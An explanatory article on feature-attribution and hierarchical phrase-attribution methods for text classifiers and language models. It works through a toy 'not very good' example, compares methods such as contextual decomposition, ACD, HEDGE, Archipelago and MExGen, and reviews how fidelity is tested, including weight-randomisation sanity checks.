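# Testing Model Explanations: Visual Inspection, Measured Fidelity and the Problem of Ground Truth

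## What a highlighted explanation claims about a model

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each technique takes one input, such as a film review, and scores every part of it by how much that part contributed to the model's output. Software usually shows the scores as colour over the text, to show which words supposedly drove the prediction. People want such techniques because a neural network computes its output through a very large number of learned weights, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction by looking at them. Some newer techniques score whole phrases as well as words and arrange them in a tree. Coloured words are easy to produce and appeal to readers, but it is much harder to find out whether they are true of the model, and researchers have tried several quite different ways of doing so.

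### From a model's output to coloured words

A text classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An explanation can be for either the logits or the probabilities. For a sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, a single number is enough, with values above zero meaning positive and values below zero meaning negative.

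An attribution is a number given to a part of the input to represent how much that part contributed to the output. A highlight shows that number as colour. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the full set of numbers as a division of credit or blame for the prediction among the input's features. A word's contribution can only be judged relative to its absence, but a network cannot always accept a text with a word missing. Most methods therefore need a reference input to stand in for the removed word, such as a blank, a padding token or a word sampled from elsewhere.

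A toy model with hypothetical outputs illustrates this. Its input is the phrase "not very good", which *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) uses to explain its method. Removing a word means deleting it, and the model outputs zero for empty text.

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0 |
| not | -1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not very | -1 |
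| not good | -2 |
| very good | 3 |
| not very good | -3 |

These eight rows fully describe how the model responds to deletions. Five common methods would turn a model's behaviour into word scores as follows.

- Occlusion removes one word from the full text and takes the fall in the output as that word's score. Taking out "not" raises the output from -3 to 3, so "not" scores -6. By the same arithmetic "very" scores -1 and "good" scores -2.
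- Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change under a tiny change to the numbers that represent each word inside the network. The table has no such numbers, so gradients have nothing to work on here.
- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them, with more weight on texts close to the original. A fit to all eight rows with equal weights gives "not" -3, "very" 0 and "good" 0.5, plus a constant of 1.
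- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance between the two.
- Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory, average the change in output when a word joins the others, over every order in which the words could arrive. With three words there are six orders, and the averages are -3.17 for "not", -0.17 for "very" and 0.33 for "good".

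The Shapley scores add up to -3, the model's output on the full phrase. In general, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients scores each sum to the model's output on the input minus its output on the reference input. Occlusion scores do not have to, and here they sum to -9.

"Good" gets a negative score under occlusion and a positive one under LIME and Shapley values because the methods define importance differently. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

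### What a single score per word leaves out

In the toy model "very good" alone gives 3, and "not" alone gives -1. If the two effects simply added up, "not very good" would give 2. It gives -3. The shortfall is the interaction, the part of a phrase's effect that is not the sum of the effects of its parts:

-3 - (-1) - 3 = -5

Joining "very" to "good" also produces a small interaction, 3 - 0 - 2 = 1. The three words' individual scores sum to 1, the first join adds 1, and the second subtracts 5, for a total of -3.

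No set of three word scores can convey this information. If the scores had to add up to the model's output for any set of words kept, the last two rows of the table would require "not" to be -6, since adding it takes the output from 3 to -3, but the second row would require it to be -1. The equal-weight LIME fit above has the smallest squared error of any additive fit, but it puts "very good" at 1.5 and "not very good" at -1.5, half the model's output in each case. It misses about a third of the variation across the eight rows. A reader who saw only the resulting colours would see "very" blank and "good" faintly positive, and could not tell that the model treats "very good" as strong praise and reverses it when "not" is added.

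*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns a sentiment model's score from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. This is an odd label for "fails", and the scores don't show that the praise comes from the double negative.

The same limitation can be stated as an assumption. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined how researchers judge explanations of language models and found that the use of heat-maps assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They list this assumption without endorsing it, and it is plainly false for a phrase that contains a negation.

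Listing every interaction is impractical for long texts. Three words have eight subsets, but twenty have more than a million. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about twenty features. Their own method reaches about a thousand by relying on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter. Hierarchical phrase attribution instead shows a tree that joins words into longer and longer phrases, with a score for each phrase. An algorithm chooses which words to join. For the toy model, such a tree could show "very good" with a score of 3 and, one level up, "not very good" with a score of -3.

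A tree implies more about a model than a row of coloured words does. It gives each phrase a score, and it also implies that these groupings, out of all the possible ones, are the ones that matter to how the model works. The scores can be wrong even if the groupings are right, and vice versa.

### Fidelity and plausibility

A sentiment model might base its output only on a numerical rating in the text. Given the review "A dull film with nothing to say. 3/10", it returns "negative", and an explanation method highlights "dull". That word had no effect on the prediction. Deleting it leaves the prediction unchanged, but changing only the rating to 9/10 flips the output. Most people would still accept the explanation at once, because "dull" is a good reason to call a review negative.

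The highlight on "dull" is plausible but has no fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. The distinction in its current form comes from Jacovi and Goldberg. The words were already in use, but they showed that researchers routinely confused the two properties or evaluated one without saying which, and they argued that each needs its own kind of test. An explanation can also have fidelity without being plausible. A highlight on "3/10" would accurately describe this model, but a reader who expected the model to weigh the prose might well think the explanation was wrong.

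Real models come fairly close to this invented one. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a system that searches for small edits that change a classifier's prediction. They tested it on a sentiment model with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB film reviews. One review praised the acting, the characters and the humour, and ended with 7/10. Changing only the score, to 4/10, turned the prediction from positive to negative. They also looked at 902 reviews where editing at most 5% of the text was enough to change the prediction. In edits that turned the prediction negative, the words the system removed most often, relative to their normal frequency, were 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10. They concluded that the model may ignore the prose when a score is present.

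A model can depend on a feature only partly. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Inverting it, so that 1 became 9, flipped 34%, and replacing it with the most misleading extreme flipped 38%. The rating clearly influences this model, but most predictions stayed the same even with the most misleading rating.

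They also checked whether attribution methods would highlight the rating. Gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring words in 64% of the test reviews, and Integrated Gradients did so in 78%. Some of the remaining 36% and 22% may be failures of the methods. But in some of those reviews the model may have based its prediction on the prose, in which case a highlight that left out the rating would be correct. The percentages alone can't distinguish the two cases, because that requires knowing what the prediction depended on in each review.

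### Highlights as evidence

An unfaithful highlight does little harm if it is only decoration. The trouble starts when someone acts on it.

One use of a highlighted explanation is to find a false cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training, which would normally be a reason to trust it. For one message, the LIME explanation gave prominent scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. The explanation had pointed to a real defect in the training data that accuracy could not reveal. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

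However, stripping the headers is a sensible repair only if the highlight is faithful to the model. If it isn't, the developer fixes something harmless and leaves the actual cue in place. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes this point about debugging, and a parallel one about clinicians who consult an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

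United States law requires a creditor who refuses a loan application to give the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring the reasons to be faithful to the decision model. The duty is partly meant to discourage discrimination. A lender whose model relied on a protected characteristic could otherwise give an innocuous reason, and the more plausible the reason, the less likely anyone would be to object. The consumer regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule narrowed other parts of Regulation B, but the duty to notify and the official interpretation still stand.

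Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with a form of Shapley value, but interactions cause the same problem here, where it can harm applicants. Shanklin and colleagues work through an invented applicant. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

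### The argument

The case for testing explanations, as opposed to inspecting them, runs as follows.

1. People use highlights as evidence about a model. Developers look to them for false cues, and lenders may draw on them for reasons that the law requires to be accurate.
2. Looking at a highlight cannot show whether it is true of the model. The highlight on "dull" would pass any inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg give the general reason: a person who already understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would have no need of it.
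3. Highlights therefore need a measured test against something known. What is known has to concern the model, and knowledge of the task is no substitute. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, draws the line in the same place: comparison with a rule that generated the data can test fidelity, provided the model has actually learned the rule, whereas comparison with human annotations tests plausibility.

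## How phrase hierarchies are computed

A phrase hierarchy needs a rule for scoring a group of words and a rule for choosing which groups to show. The two simplest scores use only the model's outputs. The removal score is how much the output falls when the phrase is removed from the full text. The keep-only score is how much the output rises when the phrase is added to an empty text. In the toy model above, removing "very good" from "not very good" moves the output from -3 to -1, so its removal score is -2. Its keep-only score is 3. Most of the methods below use one of these two scores or something between them.

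### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, left the input intact and traced the phrase through the network. Their method, contextual decomposition, writes every internal value of the network as the sum of two parts, β and γ. β comes from the phrase alone, and γ is everything else, including the phrase's interactions with other words. Words inside the phrase start in β and words outside it start in γ. The phrase's score is the β part of the final logit.

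The rules are designed for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Each update multiplies the memory and the new content by gates, which are numbers that control how much of each to keep. Gates and content both depend on the current word and the words before it, so the method has to divide a product between β and γ, which it does in two steps.

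1. A gate passes a sum through a curved function, so its value is not a sum of separate contributions. The method turns it into one by giving each term its Shapley value, with at most four terms to put in order. The bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the input, always comes first.
2. Both factors are now sums of a phrase part, a rest part and a bias part. Multiplying them out gives nine products. Phrase times phrase and phrase times bias go to β, and everything else goes to γ.

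An LSTM can represent the effect of "not" on "very good" in products of terms from the phrase and terms from the rest of the sentence. The method deliberately leaves these products out of the score for "very good", so that score does not include the reversal. Murdoch and colleagues compute the interaction by subtracting the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates from the score of the whole negated phrase.

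Singh and colleagues extended the rules to other kinds of network. They replaced the 2018 treatment of biases and activation functions after it produced noisy heat maps and implausibly large scores on deep image networks. Their main rules are these:

- **Linear layer:** multiply β and γ separately by the layer's weights W.
- **Bias:** divide the bias b in proportion to the size of the two results. β receives b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|), and γ receives the remainder.
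- **ReLU**, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero: the new β is ReLU(β), and the new γ is ReLU(β + γ) - ReLU(β).

A network with one hidden layer of five ReLU units can reproduce all eight rows of the toy table. Let n, v and g equal 1 when "not", "very" and "good" are present and 0 when absent. Scoring "very good" inside "not very good" puts v and g into β and n into γ.

| Hidden unit | Wβ | Wγ | Bias | β after ReLU | γ after ReLU | Output weight |
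|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(n) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| ReLU(g - n) | 1 | -1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 2 |
| ReLU(v + g - n - 1) | 2 | -1 | -1 | 1.33 | -1.33 | 1 |
| ReLU(n + g - 1) | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
| ReLU(n + v + g - 2) | 2 | 1 | -2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | -1 |

The middle row shows all three rules. This unit is active only when "very good" appears without "not". The phrase adds 2, "not" subtracts 1 and the bias subtracts 1, so the total is 0 and the unit is inactive. The phrase is assigned two thirds of the bias, which reduces its contribution to 1.33, and ReLU leaves that unchanged. γ must be -1.33 because the two parts must add up to the unit's actual value of 0.

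Multiplying the β column by the output weights and summing gives 2.17. Doing the same with the γ column gives -5.17, and the two add up to the model's output, -3. Contextual decomposition therefore scores "very good" at 2.17, between its removal score of -2 and its keep-only score of 3.

This number depends on the network's weights as well as its outputs. Suppose the second and third units become ReLU(g) and ReLU(v + g - 1), and the last two output weights become -3 and -2. All eight outputs stay the same, but "very good" now scores 0.17.

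*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applies the same kind of split to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It uses the split to find circuits, the internal components responsible for a task, rather than to score phrases.

### Growing phrases from single words

Contextual decomposition scores any phrase a user chooses. A sentence of 20 words has 210 runs of one or more adjacent words, too many to show. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which Singh and colleagues built on their extended rules, selects some of these runs by starting with single words and building longer phrases.

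1. Score every word with contextual decomposition and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take out the group at the front, along with any group whose score is within a set percentage of it, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each group just taken by one adjacent word, on the left or on the right, and put these candidates in the queue. A candidate's priority, or joining score, is its own score minus the score of the group it grew from.
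4. Repeat until every word in the sentence has been selected.

In the table's five-unit network, the starting scores are 1.17 for "good", -0.33 for "very" and -1.83 for "not". "Good" comes out first. Its only neighbour is "very", so "very good" enters the queue with a priority of 2.17 - 1.17 = 1 and comes out next. "Not very good" then enters with a priority of -3 - 2.17 = -5.17, at the back of the queue.

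The joining score differs from the interaction only in that it does not subtract the added word's own score. For "very good", the interaction is 2.17 - 1.17 + 0.33 = 1.33. A word with a high score of its own can therefore join a phrase early without interacting with it.

ACD trees are also specific to a class. The run above explains the positive class. For the negative class, all the signs flip, the queue starts from "not", and "not very" forms before "very good" can.

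The queue works with any function that scores groups of words, not only contextual decomposition, and later authors have used other functions.

### Scoring a phrase apart from its context

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) sets out two properties that phrase scores need for a tree to show how a model combines phrases. The first is non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores. The second is context independence, which means that a phrase's score should stay the same when the words around it change.

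The case for context independence depends on how interactions are measured. To find the effect of combining two phrases, a method compares the score of the joined phrase with the separate scores of its parts. If the score of "very good" already includes some influence from "not", the comparison no longer isolates that effect.

Contextual decomposition and ACD both lack this property, because γ enters the calculation of β. In the 2018 method it enters through the rule for an activation function σ:

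β' = ½[σ(β + γ + b) - σ(γ + b)] + ½[σ(β + b) - σ(b)]

ACD's ReLU rule does not involve γ, but its bias rule divides by |Wβ| + |Wγ|, so a phrase's score can still depend on the rest of the input. For the unit ReLU(v + g - n - 1), "very good" gets 1.33 when "not" is present but only 1 when it is absent, because the phrase is then assigned the whole bias. The 2018 formula gives 0.5 with "not" and 1 without it.

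Jin and colleagues proposed Sampling and Occlusion as a remedy. It works as follows.

1. Select the N words around the phrase p. Their experiments used N = 10.
2. Have a language model, trained on the same texts as the classifier, propose replacements for those words.
3. Run the classifier on the altered text, then run it again with padding tokens in place of p, and take the difference.
4. Repeat for 20 sets of replacements and average the differences.

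As a formula:

φ(p, x) = (1/|S|) Σ [s(x without δ; x̂) - s(x without δ and p; x̂; 0)]

Here s is the model's score for a class, δ is the set of neighbouring words, x̂ is one sampled replacement for them, S is the set of samples and 0 is the padding that replaces p. The result is a removal score averaged over many contexts. Suppose that, for "very good" in the toy model, the language model generates "not" a quarter of the time and a word with no effect otherwise. The removal score is -2 with "not" and 3 with the other words, so the average is 1.75.

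The independence is only approximate, because words more than N places away stay unchanged and the neighbours generated by the language model depend on both those words and the phrase. A related method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, applies the same averaging inside the network, at each activation function.

Sampling and Occlusion scores phrases that have to be chosen some other way. For film reviews, Jin and colleagues used the dataset's grammatical parse as the tree, so only the scores came from the model. For a task that classifies the relation between two named entities, they used ACD's queue to choose the phrases.

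### Splitting from the top

HEDGE, presented by Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it into smaller spans. At each step, it considers every possible cut in every current span and makes the one where the two sides interact least. Splitting a text of n words into single words takes n - 1 cuts.

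The interaction between the two sides of a cut is

f(both) - f(left only) - f(right only) + f(neither)

where f is the probability of the predicted class and padding tokens replace the missing words. Other spans may or may not be present while this is measured, so HEDGE takes a Shapley-weighted average over the possibilities. To keep the number of combinations manageable, Chen and colleagues vary only two neighbouring spans, on the assumption that words interact mostly with the words near them.

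The phrase "not very good" can first be cut in two places. Because the model predicts "negative", the toy outputs count with their signs reversed. Cutting after "not" breaks an interaction of 3 - 1 + 3 + 0 = 5, and cutting after "very" breaks one of 3 - 1 + 2 + 0 = 4. HEDGE breaks the weaker interaction by cutting after "very", which keeps "not very" together, so "very good" never appears in this tree. Converting the outputs to probabilities puts the cut in the same place.

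Once the algorithm has a span, it scores that span in a separate step. It runs the model on the span alone and subtracts the output for the highest-scoring other class from the output for the predicted class. This is a form of keep-only score.

### Groups of words that are not adjacent

All the trees so far group only unbroken runs of text. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that this restriction reflects how people read. A transformer computes the relations between all pairs of words in parallel, so it may well combine words that are far apart. In their example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the important combination is "has a" in one sentence and "available" in the other. A tree that merges only adjacent words can join these two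 only after merging nearly everything between them.

The algorithm starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the strongest interaction, even if they are not adjacent in the text. To measure the interaction between two clusters, it calculates how much each one's attribution changes when the other is removed, then adds the sizes of the two changes. The attributions can come from occlusion or LIME.

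With occlusion on the toy model, "not" scores -6 in the full phrase and -1 when "good" is removed, a change of 5. "Good" scores -2 in the full phrase and 3 when "not" is removed, also a change of 5, so the total for this pair is 10. The same calculation gives 4 for "not" and "very" and 2 for "very" and "good". The first merge joins "not" and "good" because their total is the highest, even though "very" is between them.

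The three methods produce different first groupings on the toy model. ACD, run for the positive class, forms "very good", HEDGE keeps "not very" together, and the method of Ju and colleagues joins "not" and "good". Because this last method can join words that are not adjacent, the number of pairs it has to check grows with the square of the text's length.

Archipelago also allows groups of words that are not adjacent, but it finds the groups and scores them in separate steps. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) argues that the size of an interaction is a poor score for a group. In a review that contains both "bad" and "awful", the second word adds less than it would alone, because the review is already negative. The interaction is therefore positive, and a display of interactions would colour the two negative words as positive.

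The detection step, ArchDetect, goes through all pairs of words and measures each pair's interaction twice, once with all the other words present and once with neutral blanks in their place. It squares the two results and averages them. Pairs that share a word then merge into larger sets, until no two sets overlap. The scoring step, ArchAttribute, gives each set I its keep-only score:

φ(I) = f(I present, blanks elsewhere) - f(all blanks)

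In the toy model, the pair "not" and "good" has a strength of (25 + 9)/2 = 17, compared with 2 for "not" and "very" and 1 for "very" and "good". If all three pairs count as interactions, everything merges into one set with a score of -3. If only the strongest pair counts, the result is "not … good" at -2 and "very" at 0. These scores no longer add up to the output, which is guaranteed only when the sets include all the interactions. The explanation therefore depends on how many pairs are counted. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting sets in image classifiers and uses Archipelago for comparison, fixes the number of sets at five.

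Archipelago gives a single level of groups, not a tree. So does SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method for long inputs. SPEX masks many combinations of words and fits a formula that predicts the output from which words are masked. Each term in the formula corresponds to a set of words, and the sets can overlap. SPEX chooses the combinations with an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, so it can find a few large terms without trying every set. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is a follow-up that needs fewer runs of the model.

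### When the output is text

All of these calculations need a number to explain, such as a classifier's score. A large language model that summarises a report produces text instead. The usual solution is to keep the original output and calculate how likely the model is to produce exactly that text after a change to the prompt. Kang and colleagues do this for question answering.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same likelihood when it is available. Many commercial models return only text, so for those the method has the model answer the altered prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the original answer. The choice of measure affects the explanation. In a test of several measures on a summarisation model, the rank correlation between likelihood-based and similarity-based scores was between 0.43 and 0.58.

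Their method, MExGen, also builds a hierarchy, but it does not get its groupings from the model.

1. A parser divides the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words.
2. The method scores the large units first, by dropping them from the prompt and recording the change in the number being explained. It can drop one unit at a time, or drop several and fit a LIME-like or Shapley-like score.
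3. It selects the few units that score highest and also pass a threshold, and breaks those into smaller units.
4. It scores the resulting mixture of large and small units again.

In one example, a model gets a short biography of Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. Its original answer, that she was born and raised in Houston, has a similarity of 1. Without the sentence about Houston, the model answers that the information is not in the context, and the similarity falls to 0.01. When only "Born in Houston" remains of that sentence, the model leaves out that she was raised there, and the similarity is 0.4. The final explanation can highlight single words in that sentence and leave the rest of the biography in whole sentences, which reduces the number of model runs.

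Somebody has to choose the units beforehand. Sarpong and Commey list tokens, spans, sentences, documents and system prompts among the candidates. *CafGa* (2025) is an interactive tool that lets users mark out their own spans.

Language models add a further complication because they generate text one token at a time, and each new token depends on both the prompt and what the model has already written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows that "what produced this word?" is therefore several questions. For example, a model asked to translate "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which helps to predict an adjective. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

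Both attributions may be correct, but they are easy to confuse. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a model's answers to 120 factual questions, with all earlier tokens eligible for credit. The model's own words received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. These figures don't show that the question mattered less, since it also shaped the model's words. Someone tracing an invented fact in a summary might fix the source document under one reading and the way the model generates text under the other.

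A likelihood score turns text into a number by measuring how probable the original answer is given the altered prompt. A similarity score instead compares the original answer with a new one that the model writes from the altered prompt, so a change in the new answer's first sentence can affect the rest of it.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this indirect influence with a graph that has a node for each token or sentence in the prompt and output. An existing attribution method supplies the links from earlier nodes to later ones. The procedure sets negative links to zero and rescales the rest so that the links into each output node sum to one.

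Suppose the final sentence of an answer draws 0.1 of its influence from prompt sentence A, 0.3 from prompt sentence B and 0.6 from an earlier sentence of the answer. That earlier sentence drew 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. Counting both direct and indirect links, A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and B's is 0.36, although B looks more important from the direct links alone. Walker and Ewetz remove negative links because negative values would flip signs and cancel out as they pass along the paths. As a result, the graph cannot show that a sentence counted against an output.

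*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) explains a language model's output without running the model. A second network, the surrogate, is trained on collected prompts and responses to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A third network then learns to mark the prompt sentences that the surrogate scores as most compatible with a chosen part of the response, with a penalty for marking too many. The marks therefore describe the language model only as far as the surrogate has captured its behaviour.

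### The methods side by side

| Method | What a phrase's score means | Reference input | Groupings it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | The part of the output that layer-by-layer rules assign to the phrase alone | None | Any run of adjacent words, named by the user |
| ACD | The same, with different rules for biases and activation functions | None | Nested runs that grow by one adjacent word at a time |
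| Sampling and Occlusion | Removal score, averaged over sampled contexts | Padding for the phrase, sampled words around it | Runs of adjacent words, in a tree from a parser or from ACD's queue |
| HEDGE | Lead of the predicted class over the next class when only the span is present | Padding | Nested runs of adjacent words, each split in two |
| Merging without adjacency (Ju) | Removal score or LIME weight of the cluster | Erased words | Nested sets of any words |
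| Archipelago | Keep-only score | Neutral blanks | Separate sets of any words, on one level |
| SPEX | Weight of the set in a formula fitted to masked inputs | Mask token | Overlapping sets of any words or sentences, without a tree |
| MExGen | Effect of dropping the unit on the likelihood of the original output, or on similarity to it | Dropped text | Paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, as a parser divides them |
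| Attribution graph | Share of the influence on an output, direct and through earlier output | Depends on the attribution method underneath | Links between single tokens or sentences |
| Sentence-level surrogate | Whether a trained network marks the sentence as influential | None when explaining | A set of prompt sentences |

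## What looking at examples can and cannot show

Papers that introduce an explanation method usually print a few explanations with a description of what the reader should see in them. Singh and colleagues do this for ACD before they turn to a survey of students, and they call these uses of the method anecdotal. They draw a definite conclusion about a model from each example, but something other than the model could have produced much the same picture.

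### Three examples from ACD

Singh and colleagues trained an LSTM to 86.2% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The network misclassified one negative sentence as positive. In ACD's tree for that sentence, "a great ensemble cast" has a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" has a negative one. The total score turns positive only where the two phrases join. Singh and colleagues concluded that the network had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the phrases.

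The score at the top of the tree is certain, because the ACD score for a whole sentence always equals the model's output. The scores lower down are less certain. If the decomposition rules gave the second phrase too negative a score, the amount added where the phrases join would be too high, and the tree would show a positive interaction that the network never learned. In the five-unit toy network above, the weight change that left every output the same also reduced the drop on adding "not" from 5.17 to 3.17. Running the LSTM on each phrase alone, and then on the two together, would help show whether the interaction is real.

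The hockey example uses an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a picture that the network labels "puck", ACD marks the puck and a player's skates. The score for "puck" rises clearly above the scores for the other likely classes only when ACD merges the two patches. Singh and colleagues inferred that the network uses skates as evidence for pucks, a bias it learned from the dataset.

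That may well be right, but a method that tends to highlight sharply outlined objects would also mark the skates. The comparison with other classes counts against the simplest version of this alternative, since an outline alone would not favour "puck" over them. A direct test, which the paper's main text does not report, would be to paint out the skates and check whether the "puck" score falls by more than it does when an equal area of ice is painted out.

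Singh and colleagues ran ACD on every sentence in the validation set, averaged each phrase's score over its occurrences, and listed the top phrases. The most positive include "glorious", "great fun" and "a pretty amazing accomplishment", and the most negative include "grotesque", "bleak and desperate" and "ultimately a pointless endeavour". The researchers offer the list as additional evidence that ACD captures meaningful phrases.

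Nobody picked these sentences by hand, so the list is better evidence than a single tree. It would also make reversed signs in a method easy to spot. But a dictionary of positive and negative words would produce a similar list without any network. So would a crude method that gave every phrase the model's output for the whole sentence, because very positive sentences tend to contain very positive phrases. Odd entries are more informative about the network, such as "sleep", which is among the three most negative single words. Few people would have guessed that from the word alone.

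An explanation depends on both the model and the method, so a strange-looking one can come from a fault in either, and a reader cannot tell which by looking at it. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) review the literature on this problem in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. The film-review tree is an example, since the model was wrong about the sentence and some oddity was to be expected.

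### Highlights from networks with random weights

If a highlight shows what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. At each stage they recomputed the highlights and compared them with the originals, using rank correlation and measures of image similarity.

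- Plain gradients changed substantially. So did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer.
- Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. Neither did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.
- Integrated Gradients gave a split result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their weights, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

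The numbers from Integrated Gradients had therefore changed a great deal, but a person comparing the pictures could easily have missed it. A linear model shows why. Let the output be

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is the brightness of a pixel and each w is a weight. The gradient for a pixel is its weight, so random weights give a picture of static. Integrated Gradients, with a black image as the reference input, gives each pixel the score wᵢxᵢ. A black pixel scores zero whatever its weight, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape under any weights at all.

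Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images these networks did no better than chance. Guided BackProp still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, and the highlights from Integrated Gradients followed the digit closely enough that an analyst might have accepted them. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network, also produced pictures that closely resembled some of the highlights.

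*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what the test proves about particular methods, arguing that the outcome depends on the images. When a photograph has one central object, the highlights for two networks can differ only slightly, whatever the networks have learned. The researchers therefore built pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to predict only one of them. The highlights fell on the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did, so the original result does not show that the method ignores the network in general.

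*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the randomisation test on an image model. Every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the random weights. Nauta and colleagues point out, however, that sensitivity to the weights is necessary for a correct explanation but does not guarantee one.

Visual inspection remains an unreliable way to judge an explanation. On ordinary photographs, some highlights still looked convincing after the network's weights had been randomised, erasing everything it had learned. Words such as "glorious" and "grotesque" could mislead people in text as edges can in images, because they suggest a sentiment to any reader. The equivalent check for ACD would be to randomise the LSTM's weights and compile the list of top phrases again.

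### What readers infer from a highlight

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced a rival technique called TCAV, tested what people learn from highlights when the experimenter has a good idea of the answer. The researchers collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each picture. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. The caption always named the object at 0% noise and was always a random word at 100%. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both.

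The four networks were tested on photographs without captions to see whether they could classify an image from the object alone. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for all four, so they could recognize cabs without a caption.

Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at highlights from the 0% and 100% networks. The highlights came from Integrated Gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the highlights of many noisy copies of the input. Each worker judged one network in six tasks. In each task, they saw four photographs with their highlights, rated the importance of the object and of the caption out of ten, and rated their confidence.

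The highlights conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of highlight conveyed the right answer, the other type did not.

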